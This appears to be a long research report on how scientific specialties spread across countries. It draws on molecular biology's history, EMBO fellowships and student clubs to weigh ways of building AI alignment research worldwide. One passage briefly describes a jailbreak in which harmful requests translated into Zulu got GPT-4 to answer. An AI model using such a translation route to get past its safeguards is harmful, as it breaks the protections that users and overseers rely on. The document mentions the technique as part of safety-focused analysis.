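Monod went to Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory at Caltech in 1936. In his Nobel lecture almost thirty years later, he called the stay a "revelation of genetics, at that time practically unknown in France" (de Chadarevian, 2015, *Monod as the founder of a new discipline*). He also remembered how freely people there exchanged ideas and criticism. But the visit did not establish a new specialty by itself, as Monod did not join André Lwoff's laboratory at the Pasteur Institute until 1945.

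The Pasteur Institute was private and did medical research, while French universities taught little genetics or biochemistry. In 1954, a Rothschild donation largely paid for a department of cellular biochemistry at the institute, headed by Monod. Two years later, he took a leading part in a meeting at Caen where left-wing scientists, politicians and business people discussed how to strengthen French research. These contacts helped in 1960, when Charles de Gaulle's government set up an agency to fund a handful of priority areas, and molecular biology became one of them, alongside oceanography and electronics. According to de Chadarevian, the historian Jean-Paul Gaudillière argues that the government was really choosing a group of people it had come to trust.

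Monod and his colleagues had the state's support but could not get their building. The Pasteur Institute's director objected that molecular biology contributed nothing to medicine, that it was not his institute's job to make up for the universities' failings, and that government money would reduce the institute's independence. Monod proposed moving to the science faculty of the University of Paris, but Lwoff refused to leave. Monod and François Jacob recruited others to carry on the university plan, but stayed at the Pasteur Institute themselves after changes there made it more welcoming. Paris ended up with two institutes, one approved in 1965 and the other opened in 1966.

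Max Perutz's group at Cambridge, which used X-rays to study proteins, had a similar problem with its host. It had outgrown the physics department, and the new professor of physics wanted it out. Perutz and his colleagues negotiated with one patron, the Medical Research Council, for one laboratory. It opened in 1962 and also housed Francis Crick and Sydney Brenner's geneticists and Fred Sanger's protein chemists. British biochemists complained throughout the 1960s that the laboratory took money from them. In France, where the Pasteur group had campaigned for a national programme, biochemists at other institutions received the largest share of the new funds.

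The French and Cambridge groups both called their work molecular biology but meant different things by it. The French plans described a merger of genetics, biochemistry and cell physiology, because Jacob and Monod had just combined their own work in those areas. The plans hardly mentioned X-ray crystallography or protein sequencing, which the Cambridge group considered fundamental. One participant recalled that the name served to unite supporters of the "new biology" against what the universities taught.

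Phage research reached Geneva through an emigrant, Jean Weigle, a professor of physics there who moved to Caltech in the late 1940s and took up phage under Delbrück's influence. He came back every summer to work with Eduard Kellenberger and Grete Kellenberger-Gujer, whose laboratory had electron microscopes. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* notes that instruments of this kind began to spread widely only in the late 1950s, when people could use them without knowing in detail how they worked. Before then a laboratory needed a specialist, so in 1953 Geneva hired Werner Arber, a young physicist, to look after its microscopes. He learned phage genetics from the people who used them.

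In 1960 Arber returned from California to work on how radiation damages microbes, a project funded with Swiss money for atomic research. While comparing strains of bacteria, he became interested in why phages grown in one strain could barely grow in another. He found that bacteria can recognise foreign DNA and cut it up with enzymes, and shared a Nobel Prize for this in 1978. In America, phage research had similarly benefited from money for cancer and polio research.

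None of the three groups simply copied an American laboratory. De Chadarevian concludes that there was no single path to molecular biology, and that individuals and chance shaped the local results. The comparison supports her, but it cannot show what happens in a place without good scientists, working laboratories and patrons with growing budgets. All three cities already had these advantages and differed in how they used them.

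### People who came back and left again

Two of the best-known scientists at the Cambridge laboratory first tried to work in their own countries. Sydney Brenner grew up in South Africa, took a doctorate at Oxford and went back to Johannesburg in 1954. He set up a small phage laboratory in a medical school there, but left for Cambridge two years later. The Argentine biochemist César Milstein returned from Cambridge to Buenos Aires in 1961 to lead a new molecular biology division at the national institute of microbiology. After the military coup of 1962, the authorities dismissed several of his colleagues. He resigned and went back to Cambridge, where he later did the antibody work that won him a Nobel Prize.

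Both men had the skill and a post at home, but neither stayed long enough to train successors. Brenner had almost no colleagues in his subject, and Milstein's host institution became politically unsafe. A fellowship to bring them home would not have solved either problem.

The skill can also fail to arrive, as it did for several years when the Cold War cut Soviet physicists off from Feynman diagrams. Or it can arrive in a form that does not suit the new place. In the 1960s Brenner made a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, into a standard animal for studying genes and development. Jacob tried to introduce it at the Pasteur Institute but failed. Around the same time, Monod complained that Brenner never came to Paris, invited him to talk about "the worms" or anything else, and tried to recruit him to run the university institute. De Chadarevian does not say why the worm failed in Paris. A likely reason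 is that nobody there had years of experience with it, but researchers with good projects on bacteria may also have seen little point in changing.

### What fellowships and courses added

In September 1963, biologists from several European countries met at Ravello in Italy to discuss what was holding them back. They agreed that ambitious young scientists were leaving for the United States, and that universities kept subjects such as zoology and botany rigidly apart. According to the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a European biologist could move to America more easily than to another European country, for purely bureaucratic reasons. EMBO grew out of the Ravello meeting and gained legal status in 1964.

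The founders of the European Molecular Biology Organization had two plans. Conrad Waddington wanted to strengthen selected laboratories in different countries and make it easy for people to move between them, while John Kendrew wanted one large European laboratory. *Between CERN and Cold Spring Harbor* (Cassata, 2026) describes the founders' model for each. The network would offer exchange and advanced training, as Cold Spring Harbor did through its courses and symposia. The laboratory would resemble CERN, the physics centre near Geneva that European governments run together.

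The network came first because it was cheaper and needed no site. The Volkswagen Foundation gave DM 2,748,000 (about €6 million in 2023 money), which paid for the first five years of fellowships, according to EMBO's *The Volkswagen Foundation*. The programme started small in 1966, with three courses, one workshop and, according to EMBO's timeline, 21 short-term and nine long-term fellowships. Governments took over much of the cost after 1969, when they created the European Molecular Biology Conference to fund the work.

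Short-term fellowships lasted up to three months. EMBO's *Fellowships Committee* explains that they were popular at first with scientists from small institutions who needed complex equipment that only larger ones had. Long-term fellowships followed the American postdoctoral model and let people who had just finished a doctorate spend up to two years at a leading centre. These carry a much greater risk that the sending country will lose the fellow. Unlike someone who goes away for ten weeks to learn a technique, a long-term fellow usually has no job or laboratory to return to, and spends the fellowship meeting people who might hire them elsewhere.

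Many people worried about a similar drain when Kendrew's laboratory was discussed. The laboratory would have at least 150 scientists, cost about $5 million to start and need $2 million a year. In April 1967 the British delegation argued that EMBO's programmes would take resources from national universities and divide European science along disciplinary lines. Kendrew had already answered part of this objection. He thought a European laboratory would push universities to create posts in molecular biology, as he believed CERN had done in physics. Only 10 to 15 percent of the scientists would have permanent or long-term positions, so most would have to leave and take what they had learned with them.

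The British also had less to gain, since Cambridge already had the kind of laboratory Kendrew had in mind. French delegates supported the project partly because the laboratory might be built in Nice. Ten countries finally signed a treaty in 1974 to build the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) in Heidelberg.

Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard's career is an example of the system working as its founders had hoped. The German biologist won an EMBO fellowship in 1975 to work in Basel, when she was "getting little help from elsewhere", as she said in a talk quoted by the German science news service idw. She then took a post at EMBL, where she and Eric Wieschaus identified the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body, and later became a director at a Max Planck Institute in Tübingen. She learned a skill abroad, found a host at home and trained many people there. But EMBO would naturally choose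 her as an example, and no published comparison shows what became of similar applicants it turned down.

The European Union's more recent Marie Curie fellowships have better figures. Two years after their fellowships ended, nearly 70 percent of fellows lived or worked in the EU and another 11 percent in Britain, according to UKRO's *End-of-fellowship surveys reveal career paths of MSCA alumni*. That is good for Europe as a whole, but the figure includes people who moved from one EU country to another, such as a Portuguese biologist who settles in Munich. EMBO's later schemes suggest the gains were uneven. In 2006, forty years after its first fellowships, EMBO began giving installation grants to strengthen science in Europe's "emerging countries", and in 2021 it added support for researchers in, or moving to, nine countries.

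One way to train students in a new specialty is to hold courses in their own region. EMBO has paid for two courses in Chile every two years since 2010, which have trained about 150 students from across Latin America. John Ewer, one of the organisers, says in EMBO's *Scientific exchange and training since 1966* (2024) that the region has no similar courses, and that students would otherwise have to compete for expensive places in the United States or Europe. The students go home afterwards, although some of them may have little equipment there.

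### How much emigration a group can survive

The professor in an earlier example left three successors, each with a post and students of their own. If two of the three settle abroad, the country keeps one successor per professor, just enough to keep the specialty the same size. If 80 percent leave for good, the country keeps an average of 0.6 successors per professor, and the specialty shrinks with every generation, however well the professor teaches.

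Now suppose that 80 percent leave but a quarter of them come back. The country keeps the 20 percent who never left and regains another 20 percent. That makes 1.2 successors per professor, so the specialty grows. A specialty can therefore grow even when most people leave, if there are posts for them to return to. Returning scientists may also bring skills that nobody at home could have taught them, and so contribute more to the group than if they had stayed.

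Emigrants who never move back can help too. Weigle kept his job in California and probably did more for Geneva from there than he could have by staying, because he brought back new phage work every summer. But he needed Kellenberger's laboratory to visit, and an emigrant whose home city has no research group can't help in this way.

Emigration often helps the specialty as a whole, because talented people move to where they can do better work. A funder who wants the most alignment research as soon as possible might reasonably pay for them to move. But the number who return matters if the funder wants research to continue in many countries, near different governments and companies.

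### What 800 applications show

The broadest recent evidence of worldwide interest in alignment comes from the Alignment Project, a grant programme led by the UK AI Security Institute. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Assessors shortlisted 101, and 60 received grants. New partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute, joined the Canadian institute and other earlier backers, bringing total funding to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million.

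The number of applications shows that researchers in many places know about alignment and can connect their work to it well enough to apply for funding. It does not measure capacity, which means having people who can do the research, colleagues who can check it, and someone to supervise the next student. One applicant is enough to include an institution among the 466 or a country among the 42. There were fewer than two applications per institution on average, so many probably came from individuals or single teams, although a strong group might have sent one joint proposal.

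A grant also attracts people who had not planned to work on the subject, which is one of its purposes. The successful projects came from fields such as economics, mathematics and cognitive science. For example, Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT will apply the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. They are among the leading theorists in their field, and their universities would have had ample capacity for alignment research even if nobody there had applied before. The number of applications can therefore understate capacity as well as exaggerate it.

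The 60 grants are better evidence, because assessors judged feasibility and the team's ability as well as relevance. The institute describes three projects to illustrate the range, and all three have leaders in North America: LawZero in Montreal, the economists at Yale and MIT, and two physicists at Stanford. Three examples cannot establish where the money went, but they show why the number of countries among applicants is weak evidence of how widely the research has spread. It would be useful to find out how many of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants were still working on alignment a year later, and where.

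### Canada and Beijing

Canada's part of the programme shows that a specialty is easier to add where a neighbouring one is already strong. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, announced four grants in February 2026. Each provided $165,000 and computing resources for one year, with a possible second year, as Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. All four recipients already worked at the University of Toronto or the University of Alberta, and three held CIFAR-funded research chairs in AI.

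The projects build on what these researchers already knew. Bei Jiang in Alberta will use statistical methods for rare events to estimate failures too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. Yonatan Kahn, a Toronto physicist, will train models on simulated particle-physics data, where researchers know exactly which process produced the data and can check what a model has learned. Wundt brought physiology's methods to philosophy in much the same way, but Kahn did not have to give up his physics post to work in a new field.

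These hosts exist because of decisions made decades ago. Geoffrey Hinton moved from the United States to Toronto in 1987 with CIFAR's support, when few people believed in neural networks, and trained students there. Some of the best left, including his doctoral student Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later co-led its team on controlling highly capable systems. Canada created the CIFAR chairs partly to attract and keep such people. The new grants are too short to pay for a whole doctorate, but their holders have permanent employers, so a student who starts on a one-year grant will not lose a supervisor when it ends.

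Yaodong Yang's career in China follows the steps closely. He took his doctorate at University College London and taught at King's College London before joining Peking University, where he leads an alignment group. He had worked on reinforcement learning, including methods that keep a system within safety limits while it learns, and the group applied this work to language models. Its method, Safe RLHF, trains separate models to score how helpful and how harmful an answer is, whereas ordinary human feedback tends to mix the two in a single score. The language model then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm under a set limit. In 2025 another of the group's papers, on why language models drift back towards their earlier behaviour after alignment training, won a best-paper award at the main conference on computational linguistics.

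The group has a professor and doctoral students and is part of a large university, which makes it much more like Kellenberger's laboratory than a student club. Its graduates can also find jobs with AI companies at home. It is less clear whether they work on alignment there, since a company may hire them to improve a chatbot. It is also uncertain how much money the wider Chinese field gets from sources other than universities and companies. If most of its funding comes through them, the research will be vulnerable to a change in what universities or the government want, though losing a foreign donor would do it little harm.

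### Buenos Aires, Tokyo and Cape Town

In many other countries, alignment has started with a community instead of a laboratory. The directory *Communities*, updated on 30 March 2026, covers online forums and local groups, including ones in Ecuador, Vietnam, Turkey, Sri Lanka and the Philippines. It describes what each group does and rates its activity. It doesn't list funders or track members' careers, so a group rated "very active" can be one that meets often but does no research.

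Two organisers started a group at the University of Buenos Aires with help from a faculty member, who emailed students, vouched for the organisers and came to most sessions. A physics professor also attended regularly. Most participants read the material before each meeting, but almost nobody did the exercises, so the organisers began to split the sessions between those who had prepared and those who hadn't. The directory now lists two groups in the city. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which it rates very active, runs courses and reading clubs and helps students do research. The other, AI Safety Argentina, meets at the university's science faculty.

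The Buenos Aires hub thus has a sympathetic host but, as far as the directory shows, nobody to supervise a doctorate in alignment. A student there who wants one has strong reasons to go abroad, and a hub that is good at preparing students for foreign programmes will speed up their departure. A professor who attends the meetings could change this by taking on one such student, even as a co-supervisor with someone overseas.

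Tokyo's groups appear to serve people who are further along. AI Safety Tokyo, which the directory calls Japan's main community in the field, holds a monthly study group on recent papers. The AI Alignment Network uses its members' contacts in universities and companies to improve alignment research in Japan and the surrounding region. Japan also has a government AI safety institute, founded in 2024. When Feynman diagrams reached Japan, physicists there had an informal newsletter and colleagues who visited Princeton. They also had university posts in theoretical physics. A study group can keep people up to date, as the newsletter did, but it adds to the research only if some of its members have the time and pay to do it. Members whose employers have other priorities may spend their whole careers in Tokyo without working on alignment.

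AI Safety South Africa, which calls itself a capacity-building organisation, runs courses and events and has a shared workspace in Cape Town. The workspace gives people with the same interests somewhere to meet every day, which Brenner lacked in Johannesburg. It could also let someone work remotely for a foreign organisation or mentor without leaving South Africa. They would count as having stayed, but their salary and research problems would come from abroad, and they might have no right to supervise students locally.

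The three cities together suggest that clubs and workspaces can bring in newcomers and give them company quite cheaply, but that supervisors and research posts are harder to provide. Australia shows that a government can supply money even where clubs are less active. Its new institute has joined the Alignment Project, yet the directory rates the community groups in Melbourne, Canberra and Brisbane only semi-active. Club activity may therefore be a poor guide to where research will take hold. It would be more informative to ask each group how many people it introduced to the subject three years ago, how many of them do alignment research now, and how many of those still live in the country.

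### Whose problems to work on

Organisers and funders in new countries have to decide whether to follow the agenda that researchers in California and London have set or choose their own problems.

Researchers in a new country have good practical reasons to join the existing agenda, which comes with courses, code, mentors and referees who understand the work. A student in Nsukka, where the University of Nigeria has a student group, can download the same open model as a student at Berkeley and get a result that Berkeley researchers can check. The central problem also doesn't vary much by country, since a model that hides its intentions would be dangerous anywhere. A small group that invents its own problem may find that nobody else can judge the answer, which makes it harder to publish and find jobs.

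Newcomers have reason to work independently, because they rarely outdo established groups by doing the same work with fewer resources. French molecular biologists did well partly because Lwoff took up lysogeny, which the American phage group had set aside. Jacob's later work on dormant phages and Monod's work on enzymes led to their theory of how cells switch genes on and off. Similarly, radio astronomers in Sydney caught errors in the Cambridge survey because they had built a different instrument.

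Independence also reduces the risk that someone else's decision will stop the work. In July 1974 American scientists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, a technique that relied on enzymes of the general kind Arber had discovered in Geneva. European biologists feared that the pause would put them even further behind. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that one told the Zurich biologist Charles Weissmann that the Americans were creating a closed shop. The fear may have been exaggerated, and the pause had serious safety reasons. But alignment researchers outside the United States similarly depend on American companies for access to the most capable models.

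Local problems are not always best studied locally, though. In 2023 researchers at Brown University in the United States found that they could get GPT-4 to answer harmful requests by translating them into Zulu and other languages with little training data. They used machine translation, so they did not need to be in South Africa. A group in Cape Town or Durban could still have an advantage, because Zulu speakers would be better able to judge whether the answers made sense and to notice failures that translation hides. The group would have to act quickly, because a company can fix a gap once someone has pointed it out.

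Following "local priorities" also risks changing what the specialty studies. AI Safety UAE's entry in the directory refers to systems aligned with "human and national interests", which could conflict. AI Safety Brazil covers AI ethics as well as AI safety, and a chapter in Sri Lanka works on everything from immediate social harms to human extinction. A group with a wider scope may win over colleagues and patrons who would ignore one concerned only with superintelligence, but it may also end up with few people who work on alignment in the narrower sense.

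The European cases support joining an established group to learn its methods while choosing problems locally. Monod had to learn genetics from Caltech before he could do anything original with it, and Geneva had to learn it from Weigle. Neither Paris nor Cambridge made its greatest discoveries alone. In 1960 first Monod and then Jacob brought puzzling results from Paris to Cambridge, where Crick, Brenner and Jacob discussed them and realised that an unstable copy of a gene must carry its instructions to the machinery that makes proteins. Jacob and Brenner then confirmed this at Caltech with Matthew Meselson. Paris would have had less to contribute if it had worked on the same problems as Cambridge.

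Funders affect this choice more than they may intend. The British institute selected proposals partly for relevance, and its staff helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their plans, so even a project in a new country had to make sense to assessors in London. That probably improved many proposals. Canada has also funded some problems of its own through grants outside the joint programme, including research networks on faked evidence in courts and on inequality between languages. A country without an organisation like CIFAR would need another funder to do the same.

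## How long student-run groups last

CIFAR's grants went to researchers who already had university posts, but at universities where no professor works on alignment, students are often the first to organise anything. They find a room, order pizza and advertise a reading course. A club like this can start within weeks and costs little to run, but its organisers graduate within a few years, and it then survives only if they hand it over to successors.

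### What the groups do

Most groups start with an introductory course, which they usually call a fellowship. A more experienced student leads a handful of others in weekly discussions, for part of a term, of readings on how advanced AI could go wrong. Those who want more can join a research project, practise running experiments on language models or hear visiting speakers. Organisers also meet promising members one to one and point them towards outside programmes such as MATS and SPAR.

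Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative in Atlanta has published unusually full figures. In 2025–26 it accepted about 170 of roughly 360 applicants to its technical and policy courses. By the end, the technical groups had shrunk to half their starting size and the policy groups to 85 percent. More than 15 members went on to paid fellowships or full-time jobs. The course is mostly a way to find the few people who will stay. The organisers had estimated a year earlier that fewer than 20 percent of people who took it became engaged members, although over 90 percent of engaged members and organisers had taken it.

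Fifteen is about 9 percent of 170, but some of those placed had probably joined in earlier years, and the organisers call 2025–26 an outlier. They also report that almost everyone who won a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in the field, showed an early interest in AI safety. Some of these students might have entered the field without a club.

Georgia Tech's organisers had much less success with the steps between the course and a job. About 40 people joined groups that worked through the ARENA exercises with help on request, but only two are still involved. The organisers also supervised six research projects and expect two to produce something publishable. Participants and supervisors ran short of time, and few professors at the university work on these problems.

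Lucy and Josh founded UBC AI Safety at the University of British Columbia in 2024, as they began their final year. They hoped to get one to three students excited about the field. Over 50 people took part in the first year, and the organising team grew from four to 12. About seven former participants now work in AI safety, and the founders guess that the group influenced at least some of their career decisions.

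Less encouragingly, when they surveyed people on the technical course about whether they intended to make a career of reducing catastrophic risks from AI, the answers barely changed between the first session and the last. Josh had expected that hearing the arguments would be enough to change many students' plans. There were 22 answers at the start and 16 at the end, so even the small difference could be due to who dropped out.

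Successful groups often lose their organisers to jobs and fellowships. At Georgia Tech, an organiser recruited a student named Parv, who was helping to run the group within a week. Parv later did a research fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Lucy spent the second half of the UBC group's first year on a fellowship in London. Kairos reports that more people now take risky steps into the field, such as leaving university before they finish. A group whose members find jobs faster has to replace its leaders more often than graduation alone would require.

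### Groups that nobody counts

Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog launched the AI Safety Seeding Initiative in July 2026 to find students who could start new university groups. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (2026), they counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. They think a group now forms only when an unusual student has learned about AI safety without a group's help, knows that support exists, and is willing to put in the time and become "the AI safety person" on campus.

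The count came from a hand-compiled list, so it may miss small or new groups. The people who compiled it also have a reason to emphasise the gap, since they are trying to fill it. A university without a club may still have people working on alignment. For example, their list of priority universities without a club includes Northeastern, where David Bau leads an interpretability group.

The University of Pennsylvania is also on the list, but it had a group that was active until late 2024. *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!* (Hazem and galchen2, August 2026) describes how two students about to begin their second year were restarting it. They had mentors and funding but were still trying to regain access to the old group's email, Slack workspace, records and page on the university's club directory. They had arrived in 2025, after the old group stopped, so they could not have learned how to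 run it by helping its organisers.

A good environment evidently doesn't keep a student group going if nobody takes it over. Penn has a research centre for safe and trustworthy AI, which held its own reading group on AI safety in the summer of 2026, and an active effective altruism group that a student group could recruit from. It has also held an annual AI month since 2024, so the old group probably didn't fade for lack of interest in AI.

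Published accounts probably make student groups look more durable than they are. Organisers of successful clubs write up what they did, both to help others and to attract recruits and funders, but organisers of fading clubs have little reason to write anything, and once they graduate there may be nobody left to ask. We know about Penn's lapse only because someone decided to restart the group.

The organisations that support these groups are better placed to measure survival, but they have mostly published other figures. Kairos counts the people who found jobs after its programmes and reports that its programme for organisers grew from 15 people a semester to over 100, but it gives no survival rate for the groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supported AI safety groups before it set up Kairos as a separate organisation. CEA says incomplete handover is a common problem that hinders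 university groups in the long run, but it doesn't give a number.

Joris, McCurdy and McKinnon (2023), in *Retrospective*, reported that 63 more or less new effective altruism groups completed CEA's training programme in the autumn of 2022. Most of those groups should by now have changed leaders at least once, and someone with the list could find out in a few days which of them still meet. The results would not carry over exactly to alignment, because the FTX collapse damaged effective altruism's reputation in November 2022. They would still be far better evidence than a collection of success stories, because the groups were chosen before anyone knew how they would fare.

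University registers could extend the study to many more places. UC San Diego's register, for example, lists its alignment group's creation date (10 September 2025), current status and student leaders. But registers differ in how quickly they show that a club has stopped. Harvard used to require clubs to register every year, but The Harvard Crimson reported that the university planned to replace this with an audit every five years. A club there could then stay on the register for several years after it stopped meeting. Clubs also change their names, which a careless count would record as one group closing and another opening. The group Chin founded at the University of Virginia as an AI safety initiative, for example, is now the Virginia AI Security Initiative.

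Such a study would also have to account for groups that have not closed. A group founded in 2025 that still meets has lasted at least a year, but its final age is unknown. Averaging the ages of existing groups would make lifetimes look too short, because so many groups are new, and counting only closed groups would leave out the ones that last longest. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They estimate the risk of death in each year among the patients who reached that year, and the same method would work for student groups.

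### The odds of several handovers

Suppose a group changes leaders every two years and each handover has an 80 percent chance of success. The group then has a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) of lasting through four handovers, or eight years. If each handover has a 90 percent chance of success, that rises to 66 percent. A supporter who raises the success rate from 80 to 90 percent halves the failure rate, which doubles the average life of a group from 10 years to 20.

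The number of handovers matters as much as how well each one goes:

| Time between handovers | Handovers in eight years | Chance of surviving them all if 80% succeed | If 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8 | 17% | 43% |
| Two years | 4 | 41% | 66% |
| Four years | 2 | 64% | 81% |

A student-run group that changes leaders every four years, with an 80 percent chance of surviving each change, lasts about as long on average as one that changes leaders every two years with a 90 percent chance.

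Nobody has measured these rates for alignment groups, but there is one rough comparison. In The Daily Campus' *Inactive clubs disband after active students graduate, trends show* (2016), a University of Connecticut administrator reported that 30 of about 600 student clubs became inactive within a year, usually because their leaders had graduated. That is about 5 percent a year, or about 10 percent over two years, which matches the table's more optimistic column.

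A new alignment group would probably do worse than that average. Connecticut's 600 clubs must include many that have already survived for decades, and these older clubs are the least likely to close. The total also includes clubs that ended for other reasons, such as one supporting Ted Cruz's presidential campaign.

The calculation also treats all groups as alike, but some are more stable than others. Suppose half of them succeed at 95 percent of handovers and half at 65 percent. The average is still 80 percent, but after four handovers about 50 percent of the groups remain, rather than 41 percent, and most of the survivors are from the stronger half. After the first few years, the remaining groups would look much more stable than new ones, even if none had improved. Someone who studied only the eight-year-old groups might wrongly attribute their survival to something they had in common,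 such as a good website.

### Starting more groups or losing fewer

A supporter can increase the number of universities with a group by starting new ones or by keeping existing ones alive. Let x be the share of universities that have a group, c the yearly rate at which universities without one gain one, and e the yearly rate at which existing groups lapse. Then x changes at the rate

dx/dt = c(1 − x) − ex

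The share stops changing when groups start as often as they lapse. This happens at x = c/(c + e), where c is the start rate and e is the lapse rate. The level depends only on the ratio of e to c, so halving the lapse rate raises it as much as doubling the start rate.

For example, if c is 10 percent and e is 20 percent, the share settles at a third. Doubling c or halving e raises it to half. Doubling c works faster, because the share approaches its final level at the rate c + e. The share closes half the gap in under two years if c is doubled, compared with about three and a half if e is halved. But staying at half then requires ten new groups a year for every 100 universities, compared with five if e is halved. Halving e also makes groups last ten years on average instead of five, which gives them more time to win over professors and learn from their mistakes.

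If 37 percent were the settled level for American alignment groups, either change would raise it to 54 percent. But the share probably hasn't settled, because most of these groups are only a few years old and supporters are still adding new ones quickly. The start rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because students will tend to start groups first at the universities where it is easiest. Hazem tried to find people to start effective altruism groups at four colleges near Penn and failed at all of them.

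Harsini and Smith, in *The State of Animal Advocacy in Universities*, searched the web and social media for animal rights and vegan groups, including defunct ones, at the top 100 American universities. They found that 76 of these universities had had a group at some time in the past decade, but only 16 had one that was active in the first five months of 2023. A count of active groups alone would have missed the other 60 universities.

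The same model gives a rough estimate of how long such groups last. A university had no group all decade if it started without one, which has probability 1 − x, and gained none in ten years, which has probability e^(−10c) (e here is the constant 2.718, not the lapse rate). With x at 0.16 and 24 universities that never had a group, 0.84 × e^(−10c) = 0.24, so c is about 12.5 percent a year. For the share of universities with a group to stay at 16 percent, the lapse rate must be about 66 percent a year, so the average group lasts only about a year and a half.

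That figure is almost certainly too low, because Harsini and Smith counted a group as active only if it had advertised an event meant to inform people outside the movement. A club that held vegan dinners, or announced its talks by email, counted as inactive. If there were 32 active groups, the same calculation gives an average life of four and a half years. The calculation also assumes a steady number of groups, but the movement may have been shrinking. Harsini and Smith work for an organisation that supports campus animal groups, and they point out that the two most active universities in the survey had its chapters or affiliates. Even so, the estimate varies threefold with the definition of "active", which is a good reason to agree on a definition before counting alignment groups.

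### The rocket group at Caltech

One student project did become a large research institution. In 1936 Frank Malina was a graduate student at Caltech's aeronautical laboratory who wanted to work on rockets, which most scientists regarded as science fiction. Two local enthusiasts, John Parsons and Edward Forman, had read in the newspapers about a Caltech lecture on rocket-powered aircraft and came to ask for help. Parsons was a self-taught chemist and Forman a skilled mechanic. According to JPL (2011), the laboratory's director, Theodore von Kármán, sent them to Malina because they were enthusiastic but needed a more methodical partner.

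Malina (1986), in *The Rocket Pioneers*, recalled that another professor doubted that rockets had a future and advised him to take a job in the aircraft industry. Von Kármán, after a few days' thought, agreed to let Malina write his thesis on rockets. He also let Parsons and Forman work at Caltech, though they were neither students nor staff. He had no money to give them. For three years the members worked without pay, mostly at night and on weekends, and at first they bought their equipment, some of it second-hand, with their own money.

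The group, which other students called the "suicide squad", first fired a motor on 31 October 1936, in a dry canyon outside Pasadena. On the last attempt that day, an oxygen hose caught fire and whipped around on the ground while everyone ran. By the following January they had a motor that ran for 44 seconds. Von Kármán then let them experiment inside the laboratory because of an encouraging calculation of how high a rocket could fly. A misfire there filled the building with corrosive gas and rusted much of the equipment, and the laboratory made them move outside.

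The group's first outside money came after Malina gave a seminar in April 1937. Weld Arnold, an assistant in the astrophysics laboratory, offered $1,000 if he could join as the photographer, and brought the first $100 in cash. In October 1938 a senior Army officer told the group that rockets had little military use. But the Army Air Corps wanted to help heavily loaded aircraft take off, and within three months the National Academy of Sciences had given the group another $1,000 to study the problem. Von Kármán became director of the project.

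The Air Corps took over as sponsor in July 1940, according to Engineering and Science's *Research and Development at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, GALCIT* (1946). Six years later the laboratory had more than 385 staff and facilities worth about $3 million. Von Kármán and Malina had left the word "rocket" out of its name because serious scientists still thought it disreputable.

The rocket group hardly had any handovers, so student groups today can learn little about them from its history. Malina was there at the first test in 1936 and still there in 1944, when he and von Kármán founded the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. By the time he would normally have left to find a job, the project could pay him. The group avoided the usual turnover of student organisations because its organisers became staff.

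Von Kármán's support required little of him at first, but the students could not have replaced it. He gave them permission, a place to work and an accepted thesis topic, which meant that Malina's work on rockets counted towards his degree. Caltech also credits him with securing the Army's money. Students who organise a reading course in alignment usually get none of this. They run it in time they could spend on their degrees, and a student who falls behind will give up organising first.

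The Army's interest was partly luck. War was approaching, and the Air Corps had a problem that rockets might solve and much more money than any university. We also remember this group because it succeeded, and other student rocket clubs of the 1930s may have had a helpful professor too and got nowhere. The closest comparison available is Robert Goddard, the American pioneer who had been flying rockets for years. He had a workshop and a launching tower in New Mexico, but he worked privately and showed Malina none of his rocket's parts. Von Kármán later wrote that Goddard was "on a branch that died". Von Kármán was not a neutral judge, since he had helped found the rocket company Aerojet, but Goddard did lack students and colleagues who could have carried on his work.

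A few alignment groups that began with students have lasted for several years. BlueDot Impact, which grew out of the Cambridge reading course, now has paid staff. The Harvard and MIT groups were well supported from early on. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes a programme that paired 20 students with research mentors, two retreats for 85 people, and plans to open an office for the MIT group in February 2023. Both groups were still active in March 2026, when they ran a workshop for students from elsewhere, though most of the undergraduates of 2022 would have graduated by then. Few other universities have so many potential mentors nearby, so it is hard to say how much the office and the retreats contributed.

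### What could make handovers succeed

Written records are the easiest remedy. Lucy and Josh advise every organiser to document their role before the end of the year. The student network oikos International goes further by giving each chapter at least two official email accounts, one of them for the president, and asking for the new president's contact details (*organize HANDOVERS*). With a system like that, Penn's new organisers could have asked a central office for the password.

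Records help much less with judgement. Nobody could build the lasers from articles alone, and a new organiser can likewise read how to run a course and still not know which professor will lend a room or why last year's discussions went poorly. Antonio, who studied failed handovers for CEA, recommends that the successor take over gradually while the old leader is still there to help. At Georgia Tech, each new organiser meets briefly with an experienced one every week or two.

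Antonio's other main recommendation is to start looking for a successor 12 to 18 months before leaving. The advice is based on interviews and organisers' impressions, not a comparison of groups that did and didn't follow it, but it seems plausible. By this standard, students who start a group in their final year are already late to begin looking. Lucy and Josh knew they were graduating and still found it hard to identify successors, although they did find some. Penn's new organisers have three years left, so they are much better placed to find theirs.

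Outside mentoring has grown fastest. In 2025 Kairos replaced Open Philanthropy as the main funder of AI safety student groups. Open Philanthropy explained that organisers had benefited from more active support than it could give. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) states that Kairos would offer each group $500 to start with, further funding based on a budget, regular calls with an experienced organiser, and a shared library of advice. For groups without a legal entity, a nonprofit holds the money and gives organisers a card with a spending limit, so the funds don't sit in a graduating student's bank account.

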